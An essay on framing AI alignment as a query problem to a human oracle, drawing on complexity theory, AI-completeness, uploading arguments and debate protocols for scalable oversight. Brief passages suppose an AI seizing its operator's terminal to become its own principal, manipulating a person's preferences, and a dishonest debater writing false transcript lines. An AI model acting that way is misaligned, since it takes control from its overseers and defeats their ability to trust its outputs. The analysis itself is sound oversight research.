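# Whether AI alignment can be stated as a query problem to a human oracle

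## Oracles, reductions and the human in the machine

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that act on the aims and values of the people they serve, rather than on goals produced by accident through training or careless instructions. Researchers have no agreed formal statement of the problem. One possible statement borrows from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how hard problems are. Complexity theorists often imagine a machine with free access to an oracle, a black box that answers one kind of question. If the oracle is a person, alignment looks like a query problem, in which a system is aligned if it acts according to the answers the person would give. Whether this statement is sound is disputed, and the answer depends on how oracles and reductions work.

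### Oracle machines, reductions and completeness

Complexity theorists count the steps a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, takes to solve a problem. According to *Computational Complexity Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a problem is usually considered feasible if a Turing machine can solve it in a number of steps proportional to a polynomial function of the length of its input, such as the square or cube of that length. The class P contains these feasible problems. The class NP, which includes P, contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time.

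For example, suppose a dinner host knows Ann, Bob, Cat, Dan and Eve, and has a list of who quarrels: Ann with Bob, Bob with Cat, Cat with Dan, Dan with Eve, and Eve with Ann. She wants to know whether she can invite k of them without inviting two who quarrel. For k = 2 the answer is yes, and anyone with the list can verify that Ann and Cat don't quarrel. For k = 3 the answer is no. Five acquaintances make only 32 possible guest lists, so she can check them all. A hundred make about 10³⁰, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every list of quarrels.

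Now suppose a neighbour has a program for a different problem, which is to decide from a list of friendships whether there are k people who are all friends with one another. The host can use it by listing every pair that is not on her quarrel list, calling those pairs friends, and running the program on the new list. Any k people who are all "friends" on the new list have no quarrels with one another on the old one. The rewriting is quick, since a hundred people make only 4,950 pairs. This is called a many-one reduction. In general, problem A many-one reduces to problem B if some polynomial-time function f turns every question x about A into a question f(x) about B with the same answer. The reduction uses one question to B and returns the answer unchanged.

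A Turing reduction also lets the procedure ask B many questions, choose each in light of earlier answers, and do its own work in between. Suppose the host wants the actual guests, but her oracle tells her only whether a peaceful party of size k exists among the people she names. She asks about parties of five, four and three, and the answer is no each time. She asks about two, and the answer is yes. Then she removes one person at a time and asks whether a peaceful pair remains. One does after she removes Ann, and still does after she removes Bob. Removing Cat too leaves only Dan and Eve, who quarrel, so she puts Cat back. She can remove Dan but not Eve, so after nine yes-or-no questions she has her guest list, Cat and Eve.

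An oracle machine is a Turing machine plus a black box that answers any instance of one fixed problem in a single step. Alan Turing introduced the idea in his 1938 doctoral thesis. The box may even answer questions that no computer can decide, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The model leaves out how the box gets its answers, but the theorist must define the problem it solves by fixing a set of questions and their right answers before the machine makes any queries.

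A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The party problem, which textbooks call independent set, is complete for NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Reducing A to B shows that B is at least as hard as A, which is easy to get backwards. Not every class has a complete problem, so theorists have to find one and prove it complete.

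### The human-assisted Turing machine

AI researchers borrowed the idea of completeness from complexity theory before they had a mathematical definition for it. The term "AI-complete" goes back to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s. In 1991 the *Jargon File*, a glossary of programmers' slang, applied it to problems such as vision and natural language, whose solution seemed to require a machine with human-level intelligence. *AI-Complete*, on the online forum and wiki LessWrong, notes that people mostly use the term to convey how hard a problem feels. In *AI-completeness*, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2007) calls a problem AI-complete if the methods that produce a solver for it would also produce a solver for any other problem that requires intelligence. This is not quite a reduction, because the solver itself need not help with the other problems. Machine translation, once a stock example of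 an AI-complete problem, has fit Chow's definition better than the complexity theorist's. The large language models that translate also answer questions and write code, but nobody got them to do so by rewriting those tasks as translation.

*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) tried to formalize AI-completeness with the human-assisted Turing machine, an ordinary Turing machine that can consult a human oracle, H. The model lets researchers classify a problem by how much of the work the person does and how much the machine does. According to *Eyal Amir*, a University of Illinois profile of the research project, Amir complained that AI had split its hard problems into elements and solved them in isolation, and so missed a computational core that they share.

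A "language", in this setting, is a set of strings for which the right answer is yes, for instance the set of all digitally coded photographs that show a cat. Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, sets out four versions of the human from Shahaf and Amir's work:

- H is a collection of languages, and the person decides in constant time whether a string x belongs to any one of them, however long x is.
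- Each language L comes with a function f, and the person needs f(|x|) units of time, where |x| is the length of x. A thick file costs more than a single line.
- Each language comes with a probability p between 0 and 1, and the person answers correctly with probability p.
- Each language comes with a utility function u, which stands for payment, because people do better on tasks that pay.

The benefit of the model is clearest in an example that *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems* (Crouser, Ottley and Chang, 2013) credits to Shahaf and Amir. Each of n samples has a numerical value, and those above some threshold w belong in class 1 and the rest in class 0. The machine does not know w. A person can classify any sample correctly, but each one takes effort c, which may be very large. If the machine works alone, it can sort the samples and guess a threshold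 between the lowest and the highest, which guarantees only two correct labels. If the person works alone, all the labels are right, but the total effort is c times n. It is better for the machine to sort the samples and show the person the middle one. If she says "1", everything above it is also 1; if she says "0", everything below it is also 0. The machine then shows her the middle of the remaining samples, and so on, until she has answered about log n questions. With a thousand samples and half a minute per answer, she spends five minutes instead of more than eight hours, with no loss of accuracy.

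The machine can save queries only if it has information about the problem's structure in advance. Given that a threshold exists, it can use one answer to settle hundreds of cases. Without such structure, the oracle has to judge every case.

Crouser and colleagues acknowledge that real people depart from the model. People get tired and bored, which makes them slower and less accurate. They make mistakes even under good conditions, so a designer may have to combine several answers to get a reliable one. (If a person is right with probability 0.8 and her errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right with probability 0.896.) A person may also ask for more information before answering, but the model doesn't allow for this because an oracle answers from its input alone. Despite these limits, *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (Crouser, Hescott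 and Chang, 2014) applied a "Human Oracle Model" to several well-known systems that assign steps of an algorithm to people, to compare how much human effort each needs.

All four versions begin with a language L, which fixes the right answer independently of what the person says. This is clearest in the version with a fallible human, because we can say she is correct with probability p only if someone has an answer key to check her against. Such a key is not hard to make for photographs of cats.

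### AI-complete, AI-hard, AI-easy

Yampolskiy wanted a theory that would do for AI what NP-completeness did for the rest of computer science, and he based it on a human oracle. The oracle is a function that takes a string and returns a string, as if a person sat at a terminal and typed replies. His HumanBest version can compute anything that any human mind can compute, while HumanAverage returns the average decision of human minds as their number goes to infinity. What either should return when people disagree about values is a separate difficulty. A computer may help the person inside the oracle only by converting the input, for example by playing a string of bits as a video. With any more help, the oracle's answers would reflect the combined abilities of the person and the computer.

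On this account, an AI problem is any problem the human oracle can solve. A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and some polynomial-time algorithm can convert any other AI problem into it. A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem Turing-reduces to it in polynomial time. A problem is AI-easy if a machine with an oracle for some AI problem can solve it in polynomial time.

Yampolskiy then argues in two steps that the Turing test is AI-complete. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden party and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine.

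1. Membership. The test asks for human-like performance, and the human oracle produces human-level performance by definition. So the oracle can solve the test, and the test is an AI problem.
2. Hardness. Take any problem h that the human oracle can solve. It has an input string, which encodes the question, and an output string, which encodes the solution. Let the judge put the input to the hidden party as a question and expect the output as the reply. The conversion takes polynomial time, so h reduces to the Turing test.

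The proof is short because the class and the problem have almost the same definition. The class is whatever the human oracle can answer, and the problem is to answer as the human oracle would. That alone is no reason to dismiss the proof. NP also has a problem that is complete more or less by construction (given a program and a step limit, does any proof make the program accept in time?), and that problem is useful because it reduces to problems people already cared about. Yampolskiy looks for similar reductions. A device that answers questions at a human level could supply the replies in a Turing test, provided that each question can include the earlier conversation, so question answering is AI-complete. Speech understanding is also AI-complete, because text-to-speech software can turn written questions into spoken ones. Chess is not, because a starting position on a standard board cannot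 encode enough information to represent an arbitrary question. Programming is AI-hard but not AI-complete, because a perfect programmer could write a program that passes the test, but some programming tasks are beyond any human oracle, and in 2012 it was not known whether a human oracle could write a program that passes the Turing test.

The hardness step has a gap, though. A judge in a Turing test decides only whether the hidden party seems human. If asked to prove a difficult theorem, the hidden party can reply that it has no idea, as most people would, and still pass. It can therefore pass without giving the answer that HumanBest would have given. The reduction works if the judge insists on the oracle's own output, but then the test becomes little more than the question of what the human oracle would say. The naive definition of alignment uses the same question, applied to values.

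### "Friendly AI-complete" and "alignment-complete"

Writers on AI risk made their own version of the label. "Friendly AI" was an early name for a superintelligent system with goals that are good for people, and LessWrong's *Fai-Complete*, last updated in 2013, calls a problem "Friendly AI-complete" if solving it would amount to building such a system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early research group on the problem, used the idea against proposals for a safe shortcut, such as an "oracle AI" that only answers questions. (Here a machine answers and a person asks, but H always means a human who answers.) The argument, which the entry takes from *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), is that somebody can ask such a machine "What should I do?", and a machine that answers correctly already contains everything a Friendly AI needs.

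This works as a Turing reduction. A simple program that asks the machine what to do, does it, and asks again would be a Friendly AI, so answering that question correctly is at least as hard as building one. The reduction does not show that every question-answering machine is as hard to build, since one that answers only chemistry questions could not be used in this program. Yudkowsky also worries about whether an AI, even a narrow one, thinks about the consequences of its answers and cares about them as the asker does, so that it would warn of harm. That is a reason for caution about narrow machines, but it is not a reduction. The case against a "nanny AI", a system of limited superintelligence that would hold back more dangerous ones, is looser still, because Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon claimed only that building it could require solving every problem that Friendly AI poses.

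"Alignment-complete" is a later, related term. Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, applied it to the plan to have AI systems do the hard research on aligning their successors. Samin argued that aligning superhuman systems takes a great deal of difficult human thought, and that a system able to produce so much of it quickly would itself be superhuman. Anyone who could automate the work safely would therefore have already solved the original problem. A commenter replied that the label was tautological, since any solution to alignment will be alignment-complete, and that it obscured the possibility of gradual progress. A long proof begins with lemmas that are easier than the theorem, and a narrow theorem-proving machine might supply some of them without being as hard to align as a general superintelligence.

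The commenter has a point, which complexity theory can make more precise. A lemma is not complete just because a theorem needs it; the whole theorem would have to reduce to the lemma. Samin claims that safely automating the research is more than a lemma, but supports this with an informal argument about how much thought is needed and how capable a system must be to supply it. Nobody has defined the class of problems or written down the reductions. Even a proof of completeness might teach us less than we hope. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL*, an essay on LessWrong, deliberately looks for a "hard core" of alignment instead of a complete problem, because many problems may be complete for unclear reasons and finding one may not be illuminating.

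Formal work on the difficulty of alignment can also do without a human oracle. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as agents reaching agreement, measures its difficulty by the number of tasks, the number of agents and the size of the state space, and concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. The human oracle is one starting point among several, and it is attractive because it seems to define alignment in a single line.

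### The query definition, and a kidney

Let H be a person or a group, and let H(x) be the answer H gives when somebody describes situation x and asks what to do. Then a system M is aligned with H if M(x), what M does in situation x, equals H(x) for every x.

This is the naive query definition. Under it, "What would H answer about x?" is alignment-complete by construction, much as the Turing test was AI-complete, since every problem of aligned action is already a question of that form. Two kinds of machine satisfy the definition without any insight into values. One forwards each x to H and repeats the reply, which is the human-only method from the threshold example and takes the full human effort for every decision. The other is a copy of H. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* starts from a similar definition, to build the preferences of an arbitrary human into a smarter machine,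 and observes that mind uploading would "trivially" meet it by scanning the person's brain, running the simulation, and letting it pause time to think. Since nobody can do this, the essay moves to a harder definition, in which an intelligent machine must quickly learn to share the person's preferences without damaging them in the process. The query definition is likewise difficult to meet because the machine must match H in a great many situations, including some that H could never have looked at, after asking about only a few.

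A hospital has one donated kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A is 35 and has waited one year, and doctors expect the kidney to give her about twenty more years of life. Patient B is 60 and has waited six years, and they expect it to give him about ten. A computer system must choose which patient receives the kidney. Here x is the pair of medical files, M(x) is the name the system outputs, and H is whoever the hospital consults, perhaps an experienced transplant surgeon. Under the naive definition, the system is aligned if, for every pair of files, it gives the name H would give.

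Some of the questions the surgeon answers are factual, such as how long each patient would live with the kidney. Shahaf and Amir's fallible human fits these questions well, because we can estimate p by comparing her forecasts with the hospital's records. Other questions are about values, such as how many years on the waiting list should weigh as much as ten extra years of life. On these, if she says "A" and a colleague says "B", no later record will show which of them was right, and it is unclear what p would measure.

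People disagree about definitions of this kind. Some think the definition is circular, because an account of alignment has to supply the right answer about the kidney, and the definition takes that answer from the surgeon. Others accept H as given, as a complexity theorist accepts an oracle. They still see a real and tractable problem in how a person with little time can supervise a system whose work is too long or too hard for her to check. Others doubt that H(x) exists, because the surgeon's answer may change with the wording of the question or the order of the two files. In that case, M has no fixed function to match.

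## The case that a human oracle assumes the values it should supply

The charge of circularity rests on a difference between AI-completeness and alignment. In AI-completeness, the human only sets a standard of performance. A translation program reaches human level if it translates as well as a person does, and its engineers have to achieve this without letting it consult a human translator. Alignment requires the engineers to get a person's values into the machine, and the query definition represents those values only as her answers. If the machine may ask her for those answers, she supplies the values that the engineers were supposed to put into it.

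### The argument in premises

1. To align a system with a person is to get her values into it, so that it acts on them in situations she has never discussed.
2. Some of those situations raise value questions, which the facts alone leave open.
3. Under the query definition, an answer to a value question is right because H gives it, and for no other reason.
4. H's answers are therefore both the standard for marking the system and the content that the system has to acquire.
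5. An oracle for H returns that content whenever the machine asks.
6. A procedure that receives the content of a solution on request has not produced a solution.
7. So a machine that acts well by consulting H has not solved alignment, and anyone who measures the difficulty of alignment by what machines can do with H has assumed the values that the theory should supply.

LessWrong uses Yudkowsky's argument about a machine that can answer "What should I do?" to explain the term "Friendly AI-complete". The argument works just as well if a person, H, replaces the machine. A short program that does whatever H says behaves as H would wish, without its programmer having learned anything about values.

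The most important premise is that an answer is right because H gives it. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, use humans as an oracle without that premise. Yampolskiy quotes a definition from the 2003 work of Luis von Ahn and colleagues on these puzzles, in which an AI problem consists of a set S of questions, a probability distribution D over them, and a function f that gives the right answers. Some fraction of humans must each answer correctly, meaning H(x) = f(x), with probability above a threshold δ. A website that shows distorted letters can check this because its own program drew the letters and so already has f. Nobody has an f for value questions about the kidney. If we use H in its place, as the query definition does, the condition becomes H(x) = H(x), which any surgeon with fixed answers meets with probability 1, even if she is careless or cruel.

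Yampolskiy's categories are equally uninformative here. The surgeon can say which patient she would choose, so a machine can solve the kidney problem with one query to her. That makes the problem AI-easy, his label for problems a machine can solve quickly with a human oracle's help. The classification is correct, but it doesn't help an engineer build a system that chooses as she would.

### Why a reduction must be weaker than the problems it compares

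A version of this difficulty arises in complexity theory. In *Complexity Theory*, a Cambridge lecture course, Dawar says that it makes little sense to talk of complete problems for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, if the reductions may also take polynomial time.

Two problems of very different difficulty show why. The circuit value problem is to decide whether a chosen logic gate in a circuit outputs a 1, given the circuit's wiring diagram and the ones and zeros fed into it. A machine can do this in polynomial time by working through the gates in order. The second problem is to decide whether a whole number is even. To reduce the first problem to the second, a machine can work through the gates, then write down 2 if the chosen gate outputs a 1 and 3 if it doesn't. The number is even exactly when the chosen gate outputs a 1, so this meets every condition in the definition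 of a many-one reduction. But the reduction has already solved the circuit problem before anything checks whether the number is even.

The same trick reduces any problem in P to any nontrivial problem, meaning one with at least one "yes" instance and at least one "no" instance. Every nontrivial problem in P is therefore P-complete under polynomial-time reductions. The label no longer distinguishes the hard problems, because a reduction measures only the difficulty it can't resolve by itself, and a polynomial-time reduction can solve any problem in P.

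Theorists repair the definition by weakening the reduction, usually to a logarithmic-space reduction, whose working memory is at most proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million characters, that is enough to track a few positions in the text but far too little to copy it. The obvious method for evaluating a circuit records each gate's output, so it needs much more memory. The circuit value problem is still complete for P under these weaker reductions, and that result is now informative. As Dawar notes, if a machine could solve this problem in logarithmic space, then machines could solve every problem in P in logarithmic space. Testing whether a number is even takes almost no memory, so it could be P-complete in this sense only if every problem in P could be solved in logarithmic space.

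The same problem also arises for logarithmic space. Every nontrivial problem that a machine can solve in logarithmic space is complete for that class under logarithmic-space reductions, so theorists who study the class need still weaker reductions. The reduction always has to be too weak to solve the problems it compares. Shepherd (2009), in *Quantum Complexity*, points out that a claim of completeness must strictly specify both how much computing the reduction may do and how many times, and how adaptively, it may call the oracle. The trouble with a human oracle comes from the number and adaptivity of the calls rather than from the amount of computing, as it did for P.

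### The proof for reductions that consult H

Let H be a fixed function from descriptions to answers, and let Q be the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve if it may consult H. Let B be any nontrivial problem in Q, and let b₁ be an instance with the answer "yes" and b₀ an instance with the answer "no". If reductions may also consult H, then B is complete for Q.

1. Take any problem A in Q. By the definition of Q, some polynomial-time machine M solves A with H's help.
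2. Define a reduction f as follows. Given an instance x of A, run M on x and let M put its questions to H.
3. If M answers "yes", f outputs b₁. If M answers "no", f outputs b₀.
4. M runs in polynomial time, and writing down b₁ or b₀ adds only a fixed number of steps. So f is a polynomial-time reduction that consults H, which the rules allow.
5. If the right answer to x is "yes", then f(x) is b₁, whose answer is also "yes". If the right answer to x is "no", then f(x) is b₀, whose answer is also "no". So A reduces to B.
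6. Since A could be any problem in Q, every problem in Q reduces to B. B is itself in Q, so B is complete for Q.

Now let A be the question "Given these two medical files, would the surgeon give the kidney to the first patient?" and let B again be the question whether a number is even. The reduction sends both files to the surgeon and outputs 2 if she names the first patient or 3 if she names the second. The hospital then runs an even-number tester on the output and gives the kidney to the first patient if the result is "even". By these rules, testing for even numbers is alignment-complete, and a pocket calculator can do it. A company that built the calculator could claim to have solved an alignment-complete problem, even though the hospital would still have to ask the surgeon about every kidney.

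The problem is worse with Turing reductions, because a procedure that may consult both H and a solver for B can get everything it needs from H and never call the solver. Even a trivial B, such as the problem whose answer is always "no", then counts as complete.

We also can't repair the definition by limiting the reduction's memory or time, as theorists did for P. The reduction in the kidney example does hardly any computing, since it only passes on two files and writes down one digit. As long as the reduction can ask H one question, the proof works for every problem that one question settles, so a repaired reduction has to limit its use of H's answers or do without them.

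Shepherd describes an oracle as access to a subroutine "whose complexity we deliberately wish to place out of scope of analysis", and warns against hiding complexity in the interface between machine and oracle. A theorist who wants to know how much a machine could do with a fast solver for independent set can reasonably assume that the solver exists, because the difficulty of building one is a separate question. But in alignment, the difficulty of getting a machine to choose as the surgeon would is the problem under study, and an oracle for H puts it out of scope.

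Yampolskiy's proof about the Turing test comes close to making the same mistake. The proof works only if the reduction produces just the judge's question, which a machine can copy without help. If the reduction must also write the expected answer on the judge's sheet, it has to get that answer from the human oracle first, which already solves the problem.

The proof shows that reductions that can query H fail to rank the problems within Q. The class still has a use, because we can ask what a machine could do with H that it couldn't do without her. Work on debate protocols, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, treats the judge this way.

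### Uploading the person

Cole Wyeth, who wrote the essay on the "hard core" of alignment, found much the same fault without using complexity theory. Wyeth's first definition requires only a smarter machine with the preferences of its human principal, the person it serves. Uploading that person meets the definition, but Wyeth calls this solution spurious.

The reason is that the machine gets its preferences by copying the principal's brain. It starts as an unintelligent scanner that somebody points at her, and the copy it makes has her preferences because it has the same structure. Nobody has to work out what she values or how a machine could learn it. An upload of the surgeon is the oracle H in portable form, and it can answer questions about kidneys for hours.

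Wyeth defends the claim that uploading satisfies the definition, because the example would prove little otherwise. The upload need not go insane from running ten times too fast, because it can live in real time and occasionally pause to think. Its values may drift, but so do a living person's. It may not be a good person, but the definition requires only that it have the principal's preferences. Wyeth concedes that some preferences depend on who has them. If the surgeon wants to go on living in her house, her upload will want to live there itself, which makes them rivals. Uploading therefore works completely only for people without such preferences.

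The amended definition requires the machine to learn the preferences quickly and without damaging them. Speed matters because until the machine has learned what the surgeon wants, it is acting on something else. Wyeth estimates that brain scanning is at least decades behind AI, so a machine that relied on uploading would first have to invent the scanner and find the right person to scan. It would therefore have to be very intelligent before it had anyone's preferences.

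The clause about damage also closes a loophole in the query definition. Without it, a machine could make its choices match H's perfectly by persuading the surgeon to prefer whatever it already planned to do, which would change her preferences instead of learning them.

Both of Wyeth's definitions mention a human, but neither lists her values. The first allows someone to install her preferences in the machine wholesale, while the amended one requires the machine to learn them. Wyeth still thinks that nearly any solution would amount to an implicit upload with more time to think, and suspects that the converse also holds, since Wyeth would agree to be uploaded by a machine aligned with Wyeth.

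A companion essay, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, develops this into a plan to train a model to imitate one human. The main difficulty is ensuring that the model has to predict only that human. In the hospital example, x would have to contain everything outside the surgeon that affects her choice. If she sometimes rings a colleague before deciding, and the call isn't in the file, the model has to predict the colleague as well. This difficulty isn't visible in the oracle model, because x is complete there by assumption.

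### H in a definition and H at run time

A forecast of rain is correct if it matches tomorrow's weather. This definition mentions what the forecaster is trying to find out, but nobody considers it circular, because she has to commit to her forecast today. It would be useless as a test of forecasting only if she could see tomorrow's weather before making the forecast.

The query definition works the same way once the machine loses its free access to H. Suppose the surgeon decides 250 pairs of files in the spring and then goes on leave. The engineers train a system on 200 of the pairs and hold out the other 50. Through the summer, the system has to choose between patients whose files she has never seen. The standard is still the name she would have given, so H is still in the definition. But the system can now fail to meet that standard, and the engineers can estimate how often it fails by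 running it on the 50 held-out pairs. The triviality proof fails at its second step, where the reduction runs M and lets it question H, because the surgeon isn't there to question about a new pair of files, and an even-number tester doesn't help the system choose.

So the charge defeats reductions that consult H, and any claim to have aligned a machine that asks H about every decision. It does not defeat a definition that uses H's answers as the standard but requires the machine to work them out itself, because the charge depends on an oracle giving its answers on request. H does that when the machine can query it at run time, but not when H appears only in the definition.

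A critic could reply that the definition still doesn't determine which patient ought to get the kidney. That is true, and no restriction on access will change it. Whether it is a fault depends on what a definition of alignment is for. Wyeth explicitly does not require the principal to be good or moral, and treats whom to upload as a separate question. On that view, alignment is fidelity to somebody's values, and a definition of fidelity doesn't have to contain those values, just as a definition of accurate translation doesn't have to contain the novel being translated. The query definition doesn't settle what machines ought to value, which will disappoint anyone who hoped a theory of alignment would. I think the fidelity reading is better for this purpose, because it is the only one that distinguishes being aligned with H from being good, and the two plainly can differ.

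Even on that reading, values enter through the choice of H. The surgeon may care most about the years of life that a kidney gives, while a panel of patients on the waiting list may care more about the wait. A system that copies either of them is aligned by definition, so the hospital's choice of whom to copy decides who gets the kidney. Yampolskiy suggests using a "wisdom of crowds" aggregate where a simple average of human answers is too crude. We can compare ways of aggregating labels for cat photographs by how often each is right, but we have no such check for the kidney. Asking H which H to use doesn't settle the matter, because we would first have to choose whom to ask.

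The machine must also be able to identify H. An oracle machine has its oracle attached by assumption, but a real system has to pick one person out of the world, and Wyeth doubts that anyone could write a formula for a particular human. A shortcut like "whoever has access to this terminal" might go badly wrong, because a capable machine could seize the terminal and become its own principal. A commenter replied that language models can pick people out with ordinary words, which are far more compact than formulas. The response was that training a model by reward may shift the meanings of its words toward whatever earns more reward.

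### Values, facts and judgement

How much an oracle reveals depends on what the machine asks it. Suppose the hospital scores each patient by the years of life the kidney would add, plus w points for each year of waiting. Patient A would gain twenty years and has waited one, for a score of 20 + w. Patient B would gain ten years and has waited six, for a score of 10 + 6w. The scores are equal when w is 2, so A gets the kidney if w is lower and B gets it if w is higher.

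The twenty years, the ten years and the time on the list are facts, or forecasts that the hospital can check against its records. A machine that asks the surgeon for these numbers saves some work but doesn't learn her values.

The weight w is a value, and no record can determine it. If the machine asks the surgeon for w, she supplies everything that was in dispute, so the charge of circularity fully applies. But the machine may need to ask only once. It can then use w to score thousands of patients without her, whereas a machine that asks for a name each time needs her for every decision. Both machines get the value from H, but the scoring machine can apply it to cases she never considered. It can do so only because the hospital supplied the formula, and her choices may not fit any formula.

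Judgement about how a value applies lies somewhere in between. Suppose a committee has set w at 2.5 and ruled that time on the list doesn't count if the patient chose to delay. B could have had a transplant two years ago, but he put it off to nurse his dying wife. If he didn't "choose" to delay, all six years count and he beats A by 25 points to 22.5. If he did, only four years count and he loses by 22.5 to 20. Everyone agrees on the facts and the weight, but who gets the kidney still depends on what "chose" means here. The surgeon's answer adds something that the rule left open. But a colleague can argue from the committee's reasons, or from earlier cases, that she has misapplied the rule, whereas under the query definition nobody could make that kind of argument against her choice of w.

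This suggests a compromise in which a reduction may ask H about facts but must get values some other way. As long as w is unknown, the facts about A and B don't settle who gets the kidney, so the triviality proof fails. But it is hard to say what counts as a fact. "Which patient will do better with the kidney?" sounds factual, but the answer may depend on how many years in poor health are worth one in good health. "Which patient would the surgeon choose?" is a factual question, yet the answer reveals her values just as surely as asking her what she values. A rule that lets reductions ask for facts would therefore have to exclude facts about what H would choose.

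## The case that the oracle is given and oversight is the problem

The surgeon can settle one kidney case in a few minutes, but she cannot check a thousand-page plan for a national transplant service. Nobody can train an AI system to write good plans of this kind without some way to tell whether a plan is good. Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI work that is too long or too hard for a person to check directly. Researchers who study it take H's answers to small questions as given and ask how much of this work people can supervise using a few of those answers.

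### Human judgement as a scarce resource

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect that if AI systems match or exceed human abilities on many tasks, people will struggle to judge efficiently what the systems do, which makes it hard to steer them with human feedback. This difficulty doesn't arise in the game of Go, where a short program can tell who won from the final board, but it does arise in drafting laws. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, give the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored and passed those laws did not know how much power they were handing over. Before anyone could trust a law written by a language model, expert lawyers would have to read all of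 it, and their work would produce the feedback for a single training example.

Brown-Cohen and Irving call supervision effective if it gives a system the same incentives in training as unlimited human judgement would. This is close to the query definition, since the right result is whatever H's answers would lead to if she had time to give them all. But her time is limited, so the theory is about how few of her answers are enough.

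Most work lacks the structure that saved the machine so many questions in the threshold example. Proponents of debate hope an opponent can take the place of that structure. For every Moses who drafts a law, an equally competent anti-Moses looks for the phrase that gives the power away.

### A debate that costs one question

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models a task as a program M that can query a human oracle H. The program can be a list of instructions in ordinary language, some of which call for judgement. H takes a question of length l and returns "yes" or "no" in one step. Many of M's steps may be queries to H, so running M for T steps could take up to T human answers.

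Suppose 10,000 people are waiting for a kidney, and the hospital uses the committee's rule about patients who chose to delay. The hospital wants to know whether a particular 60-year-old man has the highest score. M goes through the files, asks the surgeon whether each patient chose to delay, works out the scores and compares them. At six minutes a file, this would take her 1,000 hours.

In the debate, one AI system (the proponent) claims that M outputs "yes", and another (the critic) claims that it outputs "no". A simple procedure called the verifier decides between them.

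1. The proponent writes out a transcript of M's whole run, including a predicted answer to every question that M puts to H.
2. The critic names one line that it claims is wrong, along with the earlier lines on which that line depends.
3. The verifier reads only those lines. If the disputed line is arithmetic, the verifier redoes the sum. If it is a predicted answer, the verifier asks H. The proponent wins if the line is right and loses if it is wrong.

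Suppose the transcript puts the man first only because the proponent marked a woman in file 6,214 as having chosen to delay surgery, when she was too ill to have it. The critic points to that line. The surgeon reads that one file, says the woman did not choose to delay, and the proponent loses. The check takes six minutes of the surgeon's time instead of a thousand hours.

The protocol works because a transcript that ends in a false output must contain at least one line that doesn't follow from the lines it depends on. When the proponent is lying, an honest critic can run M, compare the two transcripts and name the first line that differs. If the proponent is telling the truth, any line the critic names will pass. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest system, because it still has to write a false line or challenge a true one.

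The honest system needs on the order of T log T steps, slightly more than running M once. The verifier needs on the order of l log T steps, enough to read one question and the line numbers that locate it, and asks H at most one question. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less. In the model, the proponent and the critic also query H, but only the verifier's queries take human time, because the other queries stand for predictions, drawn from training, of what a person would say.

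The verifier must be able to read selected lines of the transcript without reading the rest. If it can't, a slower protocol still works as long as M uses little memory. The proponent states what M's memory contains halfway through the run, the critic says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half. For a run of a million steps, about twenty rounds narrow the dispute to a single step, which the verifier can check with at most one question. The verifier must read a copy of M's memory in each round, so its running time grows with M's memory use.

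The same method covers problems where nobody has given the AI a procedure to follow. The proponent first writes a plan and a detailed argument that the plan will work, and M becomes the instruction to check every step of the argument. If people could verify the plan through very long reflection, a debate can verify it with a fixed number of human answers. This is the most important case for oversight, because people will want AI systems to propose plans that no person could have written. The method still requires the proponent to produce an argument in which a person could judge every step.

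### When H's answer varies

Real people don't always give the same answer to the same question, and different people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also let H be random, so that each question has some probability of getting a "yes". They illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions say to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Perhaps three-quarters of expert raters would find such a flaw in a given study, so neither "flawed" nor "sound" is simply the right answer for the transcript.

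The proponent now has to predict the probability of a "yes" at each step. But M can't continue without an actual answer, and a proponent that could choose the answers could report honest probabilities and still pick whichever answers favoured its conclusion. So the two systems draw each answer together. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the numbers and drop any whole part. If the numbers are 0.83 and 0.41, the result is 0.24, which is below the predicted probability of 0.75, so they record a "yes". As long as one system picks its number at random, the other can't influence the result.

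The critic may stop the run at any step and dispute the predicted probability. The verifier then asks H that step's question many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with the prediction. If they are close enough, the proponent wins. If the critic never stops the run, the verifier accepts the final line of the transcript.

Small errors now become a problem. A prediction can be wrong by too little for the verifier to notice, and over T steps many such errors can add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem rules this out by assuming that M is K-Lipschitz, which limits how much M's output can depend on small changes in H. For every input x and every other oracle H′, the condition is

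|P(M with H says yes on x) − P(M with H′ says yes on x)| < K × (the largest difference between H and H′ in the probability of a "yes" to any one question).

A program that picks one clause of a contract at random and repeats H's verdict on it has a K of about 1. A program that approves a contract of 1,000 clauses only if H passes every one has a K above 600. If H passes each clause with certainty, the program always approves. If H′ replaces H and passes each clause with probability 0.999, the program approves with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A change of 0.001 in the probability of each answer therefore changes the probability of approval by about 0.63.

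The number of human answers grows with K², so the protocol saves answers only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. It therefore saves none on the strict contract checker, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues use long contracts as a motivating example. If H always answered a given question the same way, the simpler protocol would need only one answer to check the same contract.

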